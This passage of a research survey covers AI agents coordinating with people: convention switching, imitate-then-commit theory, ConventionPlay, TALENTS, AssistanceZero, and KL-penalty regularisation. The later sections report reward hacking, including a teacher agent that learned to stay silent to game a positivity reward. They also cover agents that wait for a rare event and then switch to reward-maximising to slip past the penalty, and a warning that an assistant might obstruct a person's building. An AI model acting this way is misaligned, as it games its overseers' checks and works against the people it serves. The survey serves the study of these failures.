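Suppose the old convention pays r per round and a better one pays s. If the partner takes k rounds to switch and the pair earns nothing meanwhile, switching pays over T rounds when:

(T − k)·s > T·r

With r = 0.9, s = 1.0 and k = 3, the pair needs more than 30 rounds to recover the loss. If only half of partners would switch, and the agent returns to the old convention after three failed rounds, recovering the loss takes more than 57 rounds on average.

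The calculation leaves out the partner's effort and confusion, which can matter more than the score. Several experienced Hanabi players preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, even though they scored far more with Other-Play. The harm from a failed attempt also varies by task. It may be a few seconds' delay in a kitchen but a crash on a road, so a car should not test whether oncoming drivers are willing to change sides.

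### A theory of partners who learn

Because people can adapt, an agent might not have to copy them perfectly, which could make its job easier. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025) study this possibility mathematically in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*. Two players repeat a simple game for T rounds, with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player has a private type that describes their preferences.

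The theory makes two assumptions about the population:

- **Consistency.** Each player learns to reply well to any partner. Over the whole game, their average payoff is almost certainly no more than a small amount ε below what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.
- **Compatibility.** Any two members of the population almost certainly do nearly as well together as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

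Loftin and colleagues call a population with both properties *socially intelligent*. They judge the agent by comparing its partner's payoff with what the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

A consistent convention can still be a poor one. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both pick A, 1 each if both pick B, and nothing otherwise. Players who have settled on B keep picking it because switching to A alone would earn nothing, yet they earn half of what they could. Records of such players may contain no example of good cooperation.

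Compatibility alone leaves the agent no room for error. Members of a population might open with a handshake, a series of moves by which each player identifies the other's type, and never again cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. If each player has two actions, the two players can play a five-round handshake in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. If all are equally likely and the agent guesses when it meets one it hasn't seen, it must have seen about 970 of them to keep its risk of failure below 5 per cent. With ten rounds, there are over a million possibilities.

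A socially intelligent population can use handshakes too, so an agent still needs records of how its members play. The two assumptions reduce how much of that play it must copy. Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*:

1. The agent learns from the records to imitate a member of the population for a short opening of T̃ rounds.
2. It plays the opening that way and notes which pairs of actions occur.
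3. It chooses a fixed strategy to which the partner's best reply earns, on average, at least as much as the partner earned in the opening.
4. It keeps to this strategy for the rest of the game, and a consistent partner learns to reply well to it.

If two people have settled on Luigi's for dinner, for example, the agent can simply keep going to Luigi's.

With K recorded games and |Θ| possible types, the error from imperfect imitation is at most:

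N^(2(T̃+1)) · |Θ| · T̃² · log K / K

For two actions and a five-round opening, the first factor is 4,096. Imitating all 100 rounds of a game, instead of only the first five, would raise it to about 6 × 10⁶⁰. Even with the five-round opening, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with two types takes about 36 million recorded games. This is a worst-case bound, so real populations may need far fewer.

In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (June 2025), Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin apply the theory to AI assistants. They imagine a team leader, Alice, whose assistant keeps sending curt messages and allocating work unfairly despite her corrections. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, and it never asks. An assistant trained on conversations between people may never have seen colleagues withhold information in this way. Çelikok et al. conclude that direct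 imitation may be the wrong objective for long relationships, because small differences from human behaviour change how people respond.

### Do people meet these assumptions?

People clearly learn. In Overcooked, they learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way, and in Hanabi they scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. Consistency is a stronger requirement, since a player must reply well to every possible partner within a fixed number of rounds. Even the standard learning algorithm that Loftin and colleagues use only guarantees an average shortfall of at most √(ln N / 2T) with N actions and T rounds. With two actions, that is 0.13 after 20 rounds and 0.02 after 1,000, whereas two drivers at a junction usually meet only once.

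The evidence on compatibility is less favourable. In the 2022 Hanabi experiment, experts scored well with each other, but beginners did badly when paired with experts. Hanabi players therefore aren't all compatible with each other, at least in a single game with a stranger. The assumption that players are compatible is more plausible within a smaller group, such as players who use the H-group conventions.

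The theory's standard of success can also be low. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other, but a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 3. Mutual betrayal is the only outcome that leaves neither player with regret in the sense used here, so it meets the theory's standard. People who keep cooperating with each other earn more, although they violate consistency.

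The proofs also assume that the records include each player's private type, which ordinary game logs do not. Neither paper includes an experiment. Loftin and colleagues describe the final stage of their strategy as an attempt to "coerce" the partner. A partner may adapt and score well but resent having to do all the adapting.

### Testing and steering a partner

Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play train an agent with partners who never change, so it learns to follow whatever convention its partner uses. Sriraman and colleagues instead train their ConventionPlay agent with some partners who follow one convention and others who can adapt to several, but not all, conventions. The agent has to find out which kind of partner it has met and, if the partner can adapt, lead it to the best convention that partner knows.

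In a 20-round matching game, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds trying better conventions before adopting a rigid partner's. Most other agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three rounds. The table gives ConventionPlay's normalised scores (higher is better) when every convention has a different value, next to the best result from any other method in each test.

| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other method |
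|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matching | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Sharing factory work | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay's lead is largest in the factory game, where two flexible agents may each wait for the other to commit to a plan. Sriraman and colleagues put its usual loss in score with fixed partners at 0 to 5 per cent, but the loss can be larger. In a version of the factory game where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best other method.

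All the partners were programs. The adaptive partners in the table were generated in much the same way as those used in training, though ConventionPlay also did well with hand-written ones. A person might interpret ConventionPlay's early tests as mistakes and stop cooperating, which would make steering less effective than these results suggest.

### Tracking a partner who changes

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives an agent a way to follow its partner's changes of strategy. The method, called TALENTS, sorts recorded play by programs into several types of strategy and trains the agent to respond to each. During a game, each type predicts the partner's next action. The agent then updates the weight w of each type in two steps:

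1. It multiplies w by exp(−η·loss), where the loss is −log(probability the type gave to the partner's actual action), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It moves a small share α of the total weight back to an even split between the types.

The second step keeps the agent from becoming too certain. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and for ten steps one type gives the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 while the other gives them 0.2. If the partner then switches strategy, an agent without the second step needs 11 steps to favour the other type, while an agent that uses it with α = 0.05 needs three. In simulated games where the partner changed halfway through, the version without this step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

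The study also tested TALENTS with people in a harder version of Overcooked. The 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds with different agents in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both an agent trained by the earlier GAMMA method and an ordinary best response to a varied population. People also rated TALENTS higher on fluency and trust than the ordinary best response.

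TALENTS used no human data and was not compared with any agent trained on human play. The method can generalise only to people who behave somewhat like the programs it learned from. It also did badly with other programs in Forced Coordination. When it trained on the partners used in Fictitious Co-Play, it scored 34 there, compared with 56 for the ordinary best response.

### When the agent does not know the goal

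A Hanabi agent is given the score to maximise, but an assistant helping someone build a house may not be able to see that person's plan. An *assistance game* is a common-payoff game in which only the person knows what earns reward. The assistant has to infer this from the person's actions, so it benefits from asking, waiting or accepting correction when unsure.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built such a game in Minecraft, where a person and an assistant construct a house together. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the person sees the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

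With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because the blocks it placed early in training were usually wrong. Even after extensive tuning, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

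To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, half of them with an experienced player acting as the assistant, and compared several human models:

| Human model, building alone | Prediction loss on people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
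| Clone with regularised search | 1.98 | 75% |
| *For comparison:* people | – | 80% |

Regularised search brought the clone's speed close to people's and barely affected its predictions. It also produced the best assistants overall in tests with other human models. The human data guided the model of the partner, so the assistant could act in ways that no human assistant had shown.

The researchers then compared this approach with two kinds of imitation. One assistant learned to predict what builders do, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. Sixteen people built the same house alone and with different assistants, without knowing which was which:

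| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | House built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates builders | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

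The comparison favours reward-based training partly because the imitator had only nine sessions with a human assistant to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero trained extensively with a simulated person built from the same small dataset. It also had a clear reward during training because the researchers knew each plan, whereas many real goals are harder to write down, even afterwards.

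The reward must also remain shared. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to help ordinary reinforcement learning by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

### Can a strong agent get round the penalty?

Developers who train a language model to maximise reward commonly penalise it for departing from an imitation-trained model, partly to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty can fail even if the people being imitated would never misbehave.

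The penalty measures the agent's distance from the imitator rather than from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent because it cannot rule the action out. The imitator is still very close to the people, with KL(people‖imitator) of about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people, KL(agent‖people), is infinite.

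Cohen and colleagues extend this to whole plans. Their ideal imitator gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simpler ones. For any explanation of how people behave, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that they switch to maximising reward. Both fit the data from before the event equally well, so the imitator must give the switch some probability. That probability is not tiny if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

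An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to reward-maximising behaviour. If the imitator assigns the switch a probability of 1 in 1,000, switching adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, units of divergence. The imitator then predicts more reward-maximising behaviour because the history now contains it, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The total is about the same for a hundred steps or a million. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

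To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the anchor. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and its total divergence from the anchor over the conversation was limited to a budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned a steady half-point per reply. With a budget of 10, the agent did this only some of the time.

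Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's transcripts better than the agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89 per cent at the larger one. The result supports part of the argument, since the agent did steer the imitator towards a simple behaviour that people rarely show. But it does not show that reward-maximising plans are simple in general, and the behaviour in this case, a teacher staying silent, was far from catastrophic.

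### Replies and possible remedies

How much the penalty helps depends on the kind of error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can work well if large errors are extremely rare, but can fail if they are only moderately rare. Suppose the anchor has a 1 in 10¹² chance of producing an output whose reward is a million points too high. An agent that produces this output once in 1,000 tries gains an average of 1,000 points per try while diverging from the anchor by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in existing reward models appeared to be the safer kind, but warn that future rewards may differ.

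Some replies to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong question whether agents should stay close to human behaviour at all. One commenter objects that this approach stops working for tasks people can't do. Another argues that people can judge results further from their experience than they can judge methods. For example, they can reward a chess program for winning with moves they would not have chosen. A third doubts that rewards extrapolate any better than a sense of normal behaviour does. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty for departing from human behaviour may limit what a very capable agent can achieve.

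*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, prompted a similar dispute. It suggests that modern training methods make bizarre solutions less likely because they limit how far each update changes the model. A reply argues that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers watch the divergence during training because a very large value usually means that something has broken. This offers limited reassurance, since the silent teacher shows that a serious change can also produce a small value.

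Other researchers change what the penalty measures or how the agent estimates reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises differences in the situations an agent reaches rather than in the actions it chooses, and reports better results on the true goal in every environment tested. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers. With that model, training without a KL penalty worked better than with one.

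*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that some clones used as anchors become overconfident in situations their data do not cover. The penalty for departing from the clone then grows very large and pulls the agent towards the clone's poor predictions.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It considers every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible model says the person would never take an action, the agent can't take it either. The leftover probability is the chance that the agent asks a person for help, which shrinks over time. With this imitator, the penalty is, with high probability, at least as strict as one based on the real person.

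No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. It would also suit some kinds of coordination better than others, because a car halfway through a junction can't stop and ask as a building assistant can.
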